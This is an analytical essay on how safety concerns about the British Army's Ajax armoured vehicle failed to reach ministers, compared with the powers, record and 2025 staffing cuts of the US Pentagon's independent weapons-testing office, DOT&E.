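Also in December 2019, ATDU crews rehearsing for the coming trials reported concerns about vibration. The unit's commanding officer accepted advice that procedural controls and a calculator for noise and vibration exposure would keep his crews safe. The advice came from the same DE&S post that signed the safety case. The trials began in March 2020, stopped almost at once for the first Covid-19 lockdown and resumed in June.

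Shortly before the lockdown, members of the Army's safety team went outside their chain of command and approached the Land Systems Safety Regulator. The regulator's staff summarised the team's emails and documents in a report, which they issued on 6 May 2020. The report was withdrawn the next day, and no new version was issued. On 13 May the safety team sent the Land Equipment Safety Officer an updated brief that now covered noise and vibration, and officials discussed these concerns at meetings in May and June.

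The withdrawal of the report probably did not decide the outcome, because officials had much the same concerns a week later and did not escalate them. Managers in the Capability Directorate were clear that escalating safety matters of this kind was not their job but that of the Duty Holding chain, a separate line of officers who are personally responsible for the safety of an activity. Each part of the organisation could assume that another was handling the risk, and nobody formally raised it through the Duty Holding chain until June 2021.

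Sheldon also described a "leave it with me" attitude. People wanted to solve problems at their own level without troubling overworked leaders, and many felt that passing a problem up was a sign of failure. They were especially reluctant to report noise and vibration, because they wanted to understand and prove the problem first. In July 2020 officials signed the next safety case, which the Army needed before its field units could train with the vehicles. They still believed that the limitations of use were sufficient.

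The SRO and two senior equipment officials knew about the noise and vibration in general terms by the summer, but they saw it as one hazard among many. The Director Capability, whose own directorate included ATDU, had received nothing in writing about the reported injuries to trial crews and did not learn of them until the autumn.

Defence Equipment and Support had by then commissioned measurements. The Institute of Naval Medicine tested the vehicles in August 2020 and reported in September. On 9 November the senior responsible owner banned crews from driving them. The Minister for Defence Procurement heard about the problem on 13 November, 191 days after the regulator's report and about eleven months after the crews' first complaints.

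Trials resumed in March 2021, and more reports of injuries followed. In June ATDU's commanding officer sent the Director Capability a draft brief saying he was no longer content to hold the risk for trials involving long periods of driving. The brief had more force than the earlier complaints because he was handing the risk back. While he held it, everyone above him could regard the vibration as a known problem that somebody was managing. Sheldon found that formal reports with a clear recommendation generally reached senior leaders when informal complaints did not. The SRO halted the trials on 25 June, though not because of the brief alone but in response to new vibration measurements from Millbrook Proving Ground, a commercial test site.

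Sheldon concluded that senior people would have wanted to know about the problem, even when the evidence was unclear, and might have been able to help. The officials who kept it at their own level have a reasonable defence, since a few complaints about vibration in a tracked vehicle weighing over 40 tonnes do not obviously deserve a minister's time. Sheldon agreed that people should generally settle problems at a low level if they can, but said that staff can tell leaders about a problem without asking them to act. It also took far too long for anyone to put the separate reports together and ask what was going on.

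### The King and Sheldon reviews

David King, the ministry's director of health, safety and environmental protection, reported on the trials in December 2021. According to Sheldon's summary, he found failings in how people had handled the crews' concerns and in the ministry's wider system for buying equipment. By then, the limitations of use had become a separate problem. The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022) counted 27 of them in September 2021, including 22 that concerned safety and 11 that were critical to achieving initial operating capability.

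Sheldon's report, dated May 2023, contained 24 recommendations, and he warned that none was a "magic bullet". He did not want to reorganise the system. He expected many fairly small improvements to add up, and his findings show what he had in mind:

- a designated person outside the chain of command to whom anyone could bring a concern, and who could "join the dots" between reports
- structured, written briefings for senior leaders on problems
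- reports to ministers that included dissenting views
- leaders who told junior staff what they had decided about a concern, and why
- longer postings for key people, with better handovers
- a check on whether the ministry carried out what reviewers recommended

Of these, the designated person would have changed the reporting line most. The Army's safety team had taken its concerns to the regulator on its own initiative. Sheldon admired the courage of people who did this but did not think a programme should depend on their "audacity". The check on recommendations was included because outside reviewers had already given the programme sensible advice, and the ministry had followed it selectively.

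Sheldon saw no evidence of misconduct. He found errors of judgment and some "optimism bias" among senior people, and described the failures as systemic and institutional. Defense News' *Britain's Ajax program involved systemic and institutional failures* (2023) reported that James Cartlidge, the minister responsible, stressed that "crucially" the review had not found that officials misled ministers or Parliament. But Sheldon did find that reports to ministers were unduly optimistic, as was what officials told parliamentary committees. Ministers were given a false picture, though as far as Sheldon could tell, nobody intended this.

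The minister responded in the *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, telling the Commons that the programme "really has turned the corner". Soldiers he had just visited called the difference between Ajax and their current equipment "night and day". He had some basis for confidence, because the ministry believed it had a workable answer to the noise and vibration, and the vehicle had passed user trials.

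### The declaration of November 2025

The Army signed off initial operating capability (IOC) on 15 September 2025, about seven weeks before ministerial approval, according to an MP's account in the Commons record at Parallel Parliament (2026). The decision then went to Luke Pollard, the Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry, who knew enough about the programme's history to be wary. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that, the day before IOC was declared, he asked five senior people to reassure him about the safety risk, a step a later reviewer called unusual. They were the senior responsible owner, the National Armaments Director, the head of the Army, the deputy head and the Commander of the Field Army. Pollard came away with the false impression that the safety problems were in the past.

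Pollard declared initial operating capability on 5 November, though some accounts give the following day. Exercise Titan Storm began on Salisbury Plain just over a week later and ran for eight days before the Army halted it, after soldiers had been vomiting and shaking. Ward reported for LBC that 35 people across 23 vehicles were affected. UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* gave the same total and reported in January that 25 had returned to duty, eight were still under observation and two had symptoms unrelated to Ajax. Felstead's figure of 33 may exclude those two. Other outlets reported "around 30".

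Pollard ordered a review of the advice he and other senior people had received, and gave Parliament the results in January 2026. Senior officials had told him the vehicle was "demonstrably safe", but he said the written submissions to him "did not reflect the full breadth of known aggregated safety risk". The main omissions included vibration injuries and the programme's history. Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’* quoted his conclusion that people had been raising issues but they "were not being elevated to an appropriate level". The word "aggregated" suggests a gap like the one in the shuttle programme, where nobody was responsible for adding up the accepted risks.

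The senior responsible owner left the post, and the Army appointed an interim replacement. UK Defence Journal reported that Pollard paused initial operating capability and transferred oversight of the programme to the National Armaments Director. The Director was one of the five people Pollard had asked for reassurance in November.

Pollard also commissioned a review from Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority. The Simcock Review came out on 30 November 2026, the day the ministry added £2.2 billion to the programme's budget and took its cost past £8 billion. Simcock concluded that, at the time of the declaration, the vehicle was "well short of what would have been required for deployment on actual operations". It was unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quoted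 his view that leaders "failed to respond appropriately" and often disregarded their staff's concerns. Some soldiers who tested the vehicle felt that the Army had used them as "crash test dummies", according to Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*.

At least one senior officer seems to have advised against the declaration. The Greek outlet Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax* reports, citing Simcock, that the commander of the UK's land forces did not approve it and had told the ministry and the armed forces that Ajax was not ready. This account is second-hand. If it is accurate, either Pollard overruled the commander's advice or it stopped with officials or other officers and never reached him. The reassurances he received and the findings of the January review both make the latter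 more likely.

The Greek report is hard to reconcile with Felstead's list, which includes the Commander of the Field Army among those whom Pollard asked for reassurance. The report and the list may refer to different posts. If they refer to the same one, the commander may have changed their view or been answering two different questions. An officer who thought Ajax was safe for its crew but too unreliable for war could have honestly reassured Pollard, who asked about safety, and still opposed the declaration.

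Like Sheldon, Simcock apparently found no deliberate deception. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that he saw no evidence that leaders knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers. He blamed optimism bias, poor communication, and failures to listen and to check.

### Safe within limits

Two other investigations were more favourable to the vehicle. The Army's safety investigators found no single cause of the soldiers' symptoms. They identified several technical faults, including incorrect track tension and loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, and thought cold had also contributed, according to The Week's *Why ‘troubled’ Ajax tanks are making a comeback*. A panel of 51 experts from defence, science, medicine and industry then agreed with the Army's team that Ajax is safe when soldiers operate and maintain it within the correct parameters,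 and made 41 recommendations, as Pollard told Parliament in the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026).

Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly told the Commons Public Accounts Committee that the units on Titan Storm had not operated or maintained their vehicles properly, and that Ajax raises no safety concerns when they do, according to Forces News' *Army blames Ajax safety incident on armoured vehicle not being operated properly*. The MPs were not persuaded, and wrote that vehicles that injure soldiers when used outside rigid parameters "will be of little use on the modern battlefield". Nation.Cymru's *Welsh-built armoured vehicle may never be fit for combat* reports that the committee's chairman, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, was astounded to hear that proper use required maintenance checks every time the vehicle stopped.

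The expert panel and the MPs' committee can both be right. The panel judged whether Ajax is safe if soldiers follow the rules, and the committee doubted whether soldiers at war could follow them. An operational test is meant to answer the committee's question. On Titan Storm, ordinary units took Ajax into the field and could not keep it within its limits for much more than a week. The exercise produced the kind of evidence an operational test would have, but it took place after the declaration.

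The disagreement also helps explain how Pollard could hear that Ajax was "demonstrably safe" without anyone lying to him. The 2019 safety case had described the vehicle as safe to operate if crews observed the limitations of use, and the 2026 panel reached a similar conditional verdict. Anyone who believed the limitations were manageable could treat the condition as a detail and leave it out, although it was the most important part of the finding for a minister deciding whether the Army could take the vehicle to war.

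### Why the earlier reforms did not prevent the second failure

Simcock wrote that he found many of the same shortcomings Sheldon had described, even after "a complete leadership crew change". He took this as a clear sign that the problems were "cultural and systemic" and could not be explained by a few people's poor decisions.

It is strong evidence against blaming a few individuals, but it does not prove that culture was the main cause. Much else stayed the same between 2020 and 2025, including the vehicle, the manufacturer and the reliance on rules to keep crews safe. The change of leaders may also have made things worse. Sheldon had warned that the programme lost knowledge through rapid turnover and took time to rebuild it, and the submissions to Pollard left out the programme's history. People who had lived through the 2020 trials would have been harder to convince that the vibration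 problem was over.

Another possibility is that the ministry never properly carried out Sheldon's reforms. In a July 2026 statement, Pollard went through each investigation since Titan Storm but did not say how many of the 24 recommendations were in force. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the recommendations failed or the ministry failed to follow them. But the January review shows that two of the main changes were not working when they were needed. Submissions to the minister were still incomplete, and staff were still raising concerns that had no effect.

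The way Pollard checked the advice was also weaker than it looked. Suppose each of the five people had an even chance of mentioning a known safety concern. If each had looked into it separately, the chance that at least one would mention it would have been about 97 per cent (1 − 0.5^5). If all five had relied on the same briefing, it would have been 50 per cent, the same as asking one person. How much they shared is unclear, but all five were senior figures in the organisations that were buying the vehicle or would use it. The Army had also signed off IOC seven weeks earlier, so its leaders would have had to reverse their own decision. Pollard would have learned more by talking to ATDU's crews or Dstl's experts, or by reading a written list of the open safety concerns. Sheldon had already found that people on the "shopfloor" often understood the state of the programme better than those above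 them.

The standard for IOC was another weakness. According to the MP's account, General Dynamics had met all the criteria for it, but Simcock found the vehicle well short of what operations would have required. If both are right, the criteria did not measure readiness for operations, and an accurate report that Ajax had met them would still have misled the minister. Officials had already shown in 2018 that they would ease the definition of IOC to protect a date. The same MP quoted the ministry as believing that its contract had encouraged General Dynamics to put production milestones ahead of quality. The Conservative defence spokesman, Ben Obese-Jecty, blamed pressure to declare IOC before the vehicle was ready, in remarks carried by Antena 3's *Raport îngrijorător despre blindatul Ajax al armatei britanice*. He has a political interest in that conclusion, and the evidence of such pressure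 in 2025 is weaker than Sheldon's evidence for 2020.

Pollard says that evidence, not "artificial timelines", will determine the next steps, and that the ministry is "encouraging candour over reassurance". General Dynamics must now report to his office every 30 days on its efforts to improve quality. This gives the minister a much shorter reporting line, but the company reporting to him has the most to lose from bad news. The Army has also adopted an approach from aviation. Named people in the chain of command will hold separate responsibilities for operating the vehicles and for maintaining them, according to *Ajax the show must go on*, an article in the Army's magazine, Soldier. That should make it less likely that two groups each leave a concern to the other, as happened with the vibration reports in 2020.

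Simcock made no recommendations of his own and offered Ajax as a "cautionary tale" for other programmes. The most promising of the new measures may be an automatic track tensioner, which would mean that crews no longer had to keep the tension right by hand. The extra £2.2 billion includes money for it, subject to successful trials. Incorrect track tension was one of the faults the Army's investigators found after Titan Storm, and until now only a maintenance rule has protected against it.

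## The Pentagon test office that reports to the Secretary and to Congress

The British minister deciding on Ajax had to ask the people who were buying the vehicle or would use it whether it was safe. An American defence secretary can also ask a tester, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The director can write to the Secretary without anyone else's approval, and sends Congress an identical copy of the report on each major weapon. Few, if any, standing arrangements in defence give a tester a better protected route to senior decision-makers. But the director cannot stop a weapon from going ahead, and has had far fewer staff to examine weapons since May 2025.

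### Why Congress created the office

In the early 1980s the armed services tested their own weapons, and the Pentagon reported the results to Congress on forms called Congressional Data Sheets. GAO, Congress's audit office, had criticised the sheets in 1979, and in June 1983 it testified that they still left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses. Members of Congress had these sheets when they decided how much to spend on weapons.

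At a hearing the same month, Senator William Roth explained why he did not expect the Pentagon to correct this by itself. Contractors wanted to reach production as fast as possible, he said, and so did the officers and civilians running the programmes, because "their names, their reputations are at stake" (partly reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested*, 2019). Roth saw many benefits in their wish for speed, as long as somebody independent checked what the weapon could do.

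Roth and Nancy Kassebaum, both Republicans, led the effort in the Senate with David Pryor, a Democrat. They were acting on the findings of a Nixon-era commission, according to *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, an article by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. Congress created the office that autumn, but it had no director until 1985, when Jack Krings, a former test pilot, took the post.

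The Sergeant York gun was the kind of programme Congress had in mind when it created the office, and people often cite it as the reason, but its decisive tests came after the law. Ford Aerospace built the gun, two radar-guided cannon on a tank chassis, to protect armoured units from aircraft and helicopters. In 1985 GAO found that it was one of several major weapons that had entered production with little evidence from operational tests.

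By then, Time reported, Congress would release more money for the gun only if the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, certified that it met its contract specifications. The Army wanted him to approve another 117 guns. In a separate report to Weinberger, Krings concluded that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces" in simulated combat. Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of a planned 614 guns. He said that the independent tests had shown only marginal improvements over existing weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Ford Aerospace replied that the gun had met the Army's specifications. Both statements could be true, since the gun could meet its contract specifications even though it lacked the range to hit Soviet helicopters carrying modern missiles.

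The test report reached Weinberger intact, and he acted on it. The independent office deserves some of the credit, but so does Congress, which had put a condition on the money that prevented Weinberger from approving the gun without personally vouching for it. The finding came very late, after the programme had cost about $1.8 billion, though someone quoted in the Los Angeles Times objected that the money had been spent before the test office existed.

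### Colonel Burton and the Bradley

An operational test shows whether soldiers can use a weapon, but usually not what happens to them when an enemy shell hits it. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who worked on testing in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, thought the services knew too little about this. In the mid-1980s he pressed the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at the Bradley, a new armoured infantry carrier, while it held its normal load of fuel and ammunition.

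The Army's ballistics experts preferred to fire at parts of the vehicle and estimate the rest with computer models. This was reasonable, because blowing up a fully loaded vehicle is expensive and may reveal little else, whereas a series of controlled shots can show how each kind of damage occurs. Burton answered that the fire and explosion were what would kill the crew, and that a model could not predict them reliably unless it was checked against real shots. In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), he accused the Army of arranging early tests to make the vehicle look good, for example by filling fuel tanks with water. The Army disputed his account of its motives.

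The Air Force ordered Burton to a post in Alaska during the dispute. Members of Congress objected, and he stayed in Washington for a time before retiring in 1986. The Army eventually fired at loaded Bradleys and gave later versions more armour and internal liners to catch flying fragments. Burton might easily never have made his finding, because the test it required depended on one officer keeping his job.

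Congress removed that dependence in October 1986 with a law on live-fire testing, now in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. Before a major vehicle, aircraft or other system that protects its users can go beyond low-rate production, the Pentagon must take one "configured for combat" and fire at it the munitions it is likely to face. The law defines that phrase as carrying all the dangerous materials normally on board in combat, including flammables and explosives, which is what Burton had asked for. The tests must come early enough for engineers to correct the design.

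The law still allows the Army's preferred method, testing components and combining the results with modelling, as an exception. The Secretary must first certify to Congress that firing at the complete system would be unreasonably expensive and impracticable, and must explain how the Pentagon will assess the system instead. The Secretary therefore has to justify skipping a full test, whereas previously someone like Burton had to argue for holding one. The technical dispute continued, and in 1989 GAO cited its earlier finding that disagreement between those who favored full tests and those who favored computer models had slowed progress. Congress moved responsibility for live-fire testing to DOT&E in 1994.

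### From the test plan to the production decision

Two sections of American law set out how DOT&E reports its findings. One establishes the office and its access to information, and the other governs the tests of individual weapons.

1. Before the operational test, the director must approve the plan in writing, including the planned funding. The service cannot begin the test without this approval.
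2. During preparation and testing, the director can send observers and see any Pentagon records or data the director considers necessary. The service must report its results promptly. If the test reveals a safety concern, the director must see that the programme manager hears of it in time.
3. After the test, the director analyses the results and writes a report with two opinions. One is whether the testing was adequate, and the other is whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
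4. The report goes to the Secretary of Defense, the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, and the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The committees must receive it with "precisely the same content". The Secretary may attach comments but cannot change it.
5. The Pentagon may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the Secretary and the committees have the report.

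"Effective" means typical users can accomplish the mission with the weapon in the conditions they should expect, including enemy action. "Suitable" means they can keep it working and use it safely in the field, which depends on reliability, maintenance and supplies. A fighter that wins its battles but is grounded for maintenance most of the month is effective but unsuitable. The decision-maker also receives a separate opinion on adequacy, which covers whether the trials were demanding enough to reveal serious faults.

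Sending Congress an identical copy of the report strongly protects the findings from being softened. If an official played down a result in a covering note, the committees would still have the original wording. The Secretary also knows that they have it, which makes the result risky to ignore.

The director of DOT&E has the most power before a test and much less afterwards. A service needs DOT&E's signature to start its test, but the Secretary can start full production once DOT&E has submitted a report, even an entirely negative one. The director has no veto, and the law as printed in the U.S. Code does not require the Secretary to answer the report in writing or wait a set number of days after the committees receive it. The President must appoint the director "solely on the basis of fitness" but can also remove the director, and must tell both houses of Congress the reasons for the removal.

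The director's access to the Secretary has changed over time. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an unofficial copy of the current law with its amendment history, shows that until 1993 the director reported to the Secretary personally, without anyone else's review or approval. Congress removed that provision in November 1993. Eleven months later it gave the director the current right to communicate views directly to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without another official's agreement. This right is probably a little weaker than reporting to the Secretary personally, but it addresses the problem that arose at Marshall before the Challenger launch, where one manager could stop a warning from going higher.

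### What the office changed in thirteen weapons

The office's early record was poor. GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) examined six weapons and judged that testing under DOT&E's oversight was still not good enough to show whether they worked. The test results tended to be better than the weapons' likely performance in combat, and the office had had minimal effect on major production decisions.

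Nine years later, GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) was much more favourable. GAO studied the testing of 13 weapons, including the F-22 fighter, the M1A2 tank and the Javelin anti-tank missile. It put structured questions to 12 of DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programmes, and 27 from the services' test commands. It also interviewed the heads of the commands and checked all these accounts against test plans and reports where it could.

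In eight of the 13 cases, DOT&E obtained more testing than the service proposed, and in nine it obtained more realistic testing. In seven, it improved how testers collected or analysed the data. These three cases show what the changes could reveal.

| Weapon | Before DOT&E intervened | What DOT&E obtained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin missile | The Army thought technical tests were enough, after more than 50 design changes | An operational test in which troops carried the missile a realistic distance before firing | Some missiles would not leave the launch tube, and the Army redesigned the faulty part |
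| C-17 transport aircraft | The Air Force wanted to leave a mass parachute drop until after the production decision | A drop with part of a brigade | Turbulence from aircraft in close formation could make parachutes collapse, so the Army did not approve such drops |
| AH-64D Apache helicopter | The comparison with the older Apache was not part of the Army's plan | Trials of both models under the same conditions | The new model had four times as many successful attacks and no friendly-fire incidents, against 34 |

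The extra trials showed that the Army had a much better helicopter in the Apache, which is a useful counterexample to the idea that testers exist to find fault.

DOT&E also interpreted the same data differently from the service in five cases. The Air Force rated Joint STARS, an aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground by radar, "suitable with deficiencies". DOT&E concluded that it was unsuitable as tested and had demonstrated only 18 of 71 performance criteria. The two also disagreed about what to write when hills blocked the radar's view. The Air Force used the phrase "nothing significant to report". DOT&E objected because the crew could not see anything at all. A commander reading that phrase might have thought the area was empty.

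The Pentagon approved full production of Joint STARS, the C-17 and the M1A2 tank even though DOT&E had reported that none of the three had proved both effective and suitable. In each case, the decision-maker received the finding intact and overruled it.

DOT&E was overruled and failed to hold back production of the tank, but its finding still led to the tank being made safe. In the 1993 tests, the turret had moved without a command and the machine gun had fired by accident. The Army considered the tank suitable and saw no need for further tests, but DOT&E got a requirement for them into a letter from the Secretary that went to Congress with its report. When the faults appeared again in 1995, the Army suspended the test to make more changes. Trials resumed in July 1996, and testers saw no further instances.

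This kind of follow-up was the weakest part of the office's authority. The services argued that DOT&E could observe tests held after the production decision, but that these tests did not need its approval. The Air Force sent it plans for two such tests too late for a proper review. There was also no requirement to give Congress a full report on whether the repairs had worked. GAO recommended requiring one, but the Pentagon agreed only in part, saying that the annual report would cover the results.

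GAO's evidence is better on how the office influences a test than on how often it does so, which it covers poorly. GAO deliberately included only weapons that DOT&E and the service's lead tester had identified as affected by the office, so the figure of eight in 13 cannot be extended to the roughly 200 programmes on the office's list. GAO also said it could not judge whether the extra tests were worth their cost or were necessary for the production decision. Its evidence could also understate the office's influence, because GAO could not measure deterrence. If a service planned a realistic test because it expected DOT&E to demand one, GAO's table would show no effect.

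Testers inside the services gave some of the strongest evidence for the office, since they had the most reason to resent it. Almost all their commanders and action officers supported an independent office, even when they disliked its demands on particular weapons. One of the office's less visible functions was to make it easier for service testers to say something unpopular, because DOT&E would separately say the same. Without that support, testers could easily be isolated. One DOT&E officer described being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people that was supposed to reach a consensus.

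### Whether testing delays weapons

Programme managers have complained since the 1980s that DOT&E delays their programmes. The office and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that supplies much of the office's technical staff, studied the causes of delays. A 2011 review covered 67 programmes that had fallen seriously behind, and a 2014 update covered 115. They mainly found that tests had usually revealed a fault that then took time to fix. Problems with conducting the tests, such as a shortage of targets or range time, contributed in a minority of cases and were rarely if ever the only cause.

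The distinction is sound. If a missile fails to leave its launch tube in a test, the faulty design caused the delay, and without the test the fault would have been discovered in combat. But IDA depends on DOT&E for work, so it was not a neutral judge of whether DOT&E burdened programmes unnecessarily. Its studies also started with delayed programmes, so they provide little evidence about programmes that stayed roughly on schedule but spent time and money on tests that found nothing wrong. Those cases matter most to the complaint against the office. GAO, which had no such stake, reported in 2015 that the office and programmes had few serious disputes and that these had a limited effect on cost and schedule. The complaint therefore looks exaggerated, though not baseless.

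Critics have a stronger argument about the timing of tests. GAO noted in 1997 that programmes often entered operational testing before they were ready in order to keep to the schedule. An operational test is an expensive way to discover a fault that an engineer could have found in a bench test two years earlier. The remedy is better testing during development, but the law lets the director only advise on that.

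### The F-35 and missile defence

The F-35 fighter began its formal operational test in December 2018, and the Pentagon expected to decide on full production about a year later. Part of the test needed a simulator, because no range in the United States could reproduce the dense air defences the aircraft might face. DOT&E insisted on 64 simulated missions. The simulator was years late, and pilots did not finish the missions until September 2023. The Pentagon received the director's report early in 2024 and approved full production that March.

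The rule therefore held for more than four years against the most expensive weapon programme in history, but its practical effect was much less impressive. By then the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft to the United States and its allies, all from batches officially classed as low-rate. The law allows the initial American purchase to exceed a tenth of the planned total if the Pentagon explains why. Output was already around 150 aircraft a year, and approval was not expected to raise it. Meanwhile, DOT&E had reported year after year that too few of the aircraft were fit to fly on a given day.

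The delay also made the findings out of date. The tested aircraft had older computers and displays than the aircraft leaving the factory by March 2024, and the Pentagon was refusing delivery of the new aircraft because their software was not ready. AI developers can face a similar problem when a model changes after it has been evaluated.

The test still informed pilots' tactics, upgrades and purchases by other countries. But a rule that forbids "full" production does little to constrain a programme that can build a thousand aircraft without full-production approval. The main decisions to buy the F-35 were the yearly budgets, which Congress voted for when DOT&E's interim reports were available but the final one was not.

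With missile defence, the decision to field the weapon came before most of the evidence. Concerned about North Korea, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon in December 2002 to have a system ready by 2004 that could shoot down a small number of long-range missiles. The Pentagon had already exempted the Missile Defense Agency, which was building the system, from many of the usual acquisition rules. Weapons normally have to complete operational testing before they move from low-rate to full production, but this system did not have to make that move, so the requirement never took effect. The agency put the first interceptors in silos in Alaska in July 2004. DOT&E said in its annual reports that there had been too few realistic tests to assess what the system could do. In the first two intercept tests after the deployment, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not leave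 its silo.

The administration could argue for going ahead because the United States had no other defence against such a missile, and even an unreliable interceptor might stop one or make an enemy hesitate. The developers also needed some of the equipment in place to test it realistically. If each interceptor had a 30 per cent chance of success, four fired at one missile would hit it 76 per cent of the time, provided their failures were independent (1 − 0.7^4). But that independence is doubtful, because a shared design fault could make all four fail together, and only testing could show whether there was one. No one had a good basis for choosing 30 per cent over 10 per cent, either. With 10 per cent, four interceptors would succeed 34 per cent of the time, and a president who trusted the higher figure might take risks in a crisis that the lower one would not justify.

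Congress closed the gap slowly. In 2006 it required DOT&E to report as soon as practicable whenever the Pentagon put a major weapon into use before the full production decision. In 2008 it gave the director access to the Missile Defense Agency's test results and the right to send observers. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress did not explicitly add missile defence to the rule on completing operational tests until December 2017, more than 13 years after the first interceptors were installed in silos.

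The director could do little to change the decision in either case. The F-35's testers eventually produced a full set of findings, but the Pentagon received them after it had made most of its choices. On missile defence, the director had almost no findings to deliver in 2004 and could honestly report only that nobody knew how well it worked.

### The restricted reports

DOT&E also sends the Pentagon's leaders and Congress an annual report on all the weapons it oversees. Reports on individual weapons are commonly secret, so the annual report is often the only independent account of how a weapon is performing that outsiders can read, including the soldiers who will use the weapon.

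In 2016 Congress set the annual report requirement to expire after January 2021, then postponed that date twice and removed the expiry date in 2021. Public access to the report was also at risk because of a gap in the law, which used to require an unclassified version if the director sent Congress a classified one. The Pentagon marks some unclassified documents "controlled unclassified information", which restricts their release, so the director could meet the requirement without making anything public. In January 2022 DOT&E produced a controlled edition for officials and Congress and a public edition with less detail on several weapons.

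One argument for restricting the full edition is that it would give an adversary a single list of weaknesses across the American armed forces, even if no one entry was secret. The people making the decisions would still see everything. But they also face outside pressure from journalists and from allies thinking of buying the same weapon, and a Secretary can more comfortably overrule a finding that few people have read.

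Congress amended the law in December 2022. When the director sends Congress a classified or controlled report, the director must now also send a version that can be released to the public without restriction. The director still decides how much that version includes, so one that listed every weapon but gave little information about any of them would satisfy the law.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work done elsewhere. He argued that the office repeated the work of the services' own testers and slowed weapons delivery. He estimated the savings at $300 million a year.

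GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review that Congress had requested, gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
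| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of its posts within weeks and had regained about a quarter of them by January. The land warfare area, which would examine an American counterpart of Ajax, still had only five of its original 19 posts. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, including staffing.

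Hegseth's point about duplication has some merit, since the services run the tests and DOT&E reviews their plans, watches the trials and analyses the data again. But a second analysis is wasteful only if it normally agrees with the first, and in five of GAO's 13 cases from the 1990s it did not. Cutting posts also cannot account for most of the $300 million in savings. Even at $250,000 each, the 59 posts cut by June 2025 would save about $15 million. The rest would have to come from contracts and other spending, including the technical support that a small office needs more than a large one.

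The Sergeant York's $1.8 billion is roughly $5.5 billion in today's prices, or about 18 years of the promised savings. The cuts would therefore lose money if a weaker test office let through more than one additional failure of that size every 18 years. This estimate leaves out the risk to crews. But it may also overstate the loss, because it assumes that the work Hegseth cut would have caught the failure in time, which DOT&E did not manage with the Sergeant York.

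Staff numbers alone do not show that the office has become too small. In 1997 it had 41 authorised posts for 219 programmes, or 5.3 programmes per post. The figure was 3.0 just before Hegseth's order, using the 2024 list, and 3.8 in January 2026. The counts are not fully comparable, because the older one left out live-fire staff and the office now does more work on cyber security and software. Still, the office did useful work in the 1990s with more programmes per post. The 2026 figure looks tolerable largely because the office removed 92 programmes from its list. With the earlier list, the 45 posts would have 5.9 programmes each.

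GAO's findings about the work itself are more worrying. Action officers told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stoppage on IDA's support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, because IDA managed the database. Officers following classified programmes also lost some of their secure workspace.

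These officers have an obvious interest in a larger office, and their warning is a prediction, but it is plausible. It would be difficult to check, because nobody can count the faults that testers did not document. The cuts left every legal step in place. The director still approves the plan, writes the report and sends it to Congress. But an officer who has never worked on submarines may approve a plan that an expert would have sent back, and then everyone up to the Secretary will receive an accurate report of an undemanding test. The most likely harm is therefore that faults go undocumented, even though the process for reporting them still works.

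Programmes outside the traditional categories are more likely to escape DOT&E's oversight. The Pentagon increasingly uses a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment that it can field within about five years. DOT&E's officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The director can choose to treat another programme as a major one, which brings it under the rules on test plans and reports, but a short-staffed office has reason to avoid the extra work. The military also acquires much of its AI by routes outside the oversight list. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes in some form.

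### What Congress changed after the cuts

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The act requires the Secretary to ensure that the budget request for DOT&E is large enough for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, but it does not restore a particular number of posts. It also gives the director explicit authority to hire research centres such as IDA to plan tests, analyse data and draft reports, and requires the Secretary to provide enough money for those contracts.

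These provisions address much of what Hegseth did, but he also decides what counts as enough staff. To check his judgment, Congress has to examine the office's work, which is harder than counting posts. Congress could have set a minimum staff size, but a fixed number would soon be out of date and might become the most that any Secretary would provide.

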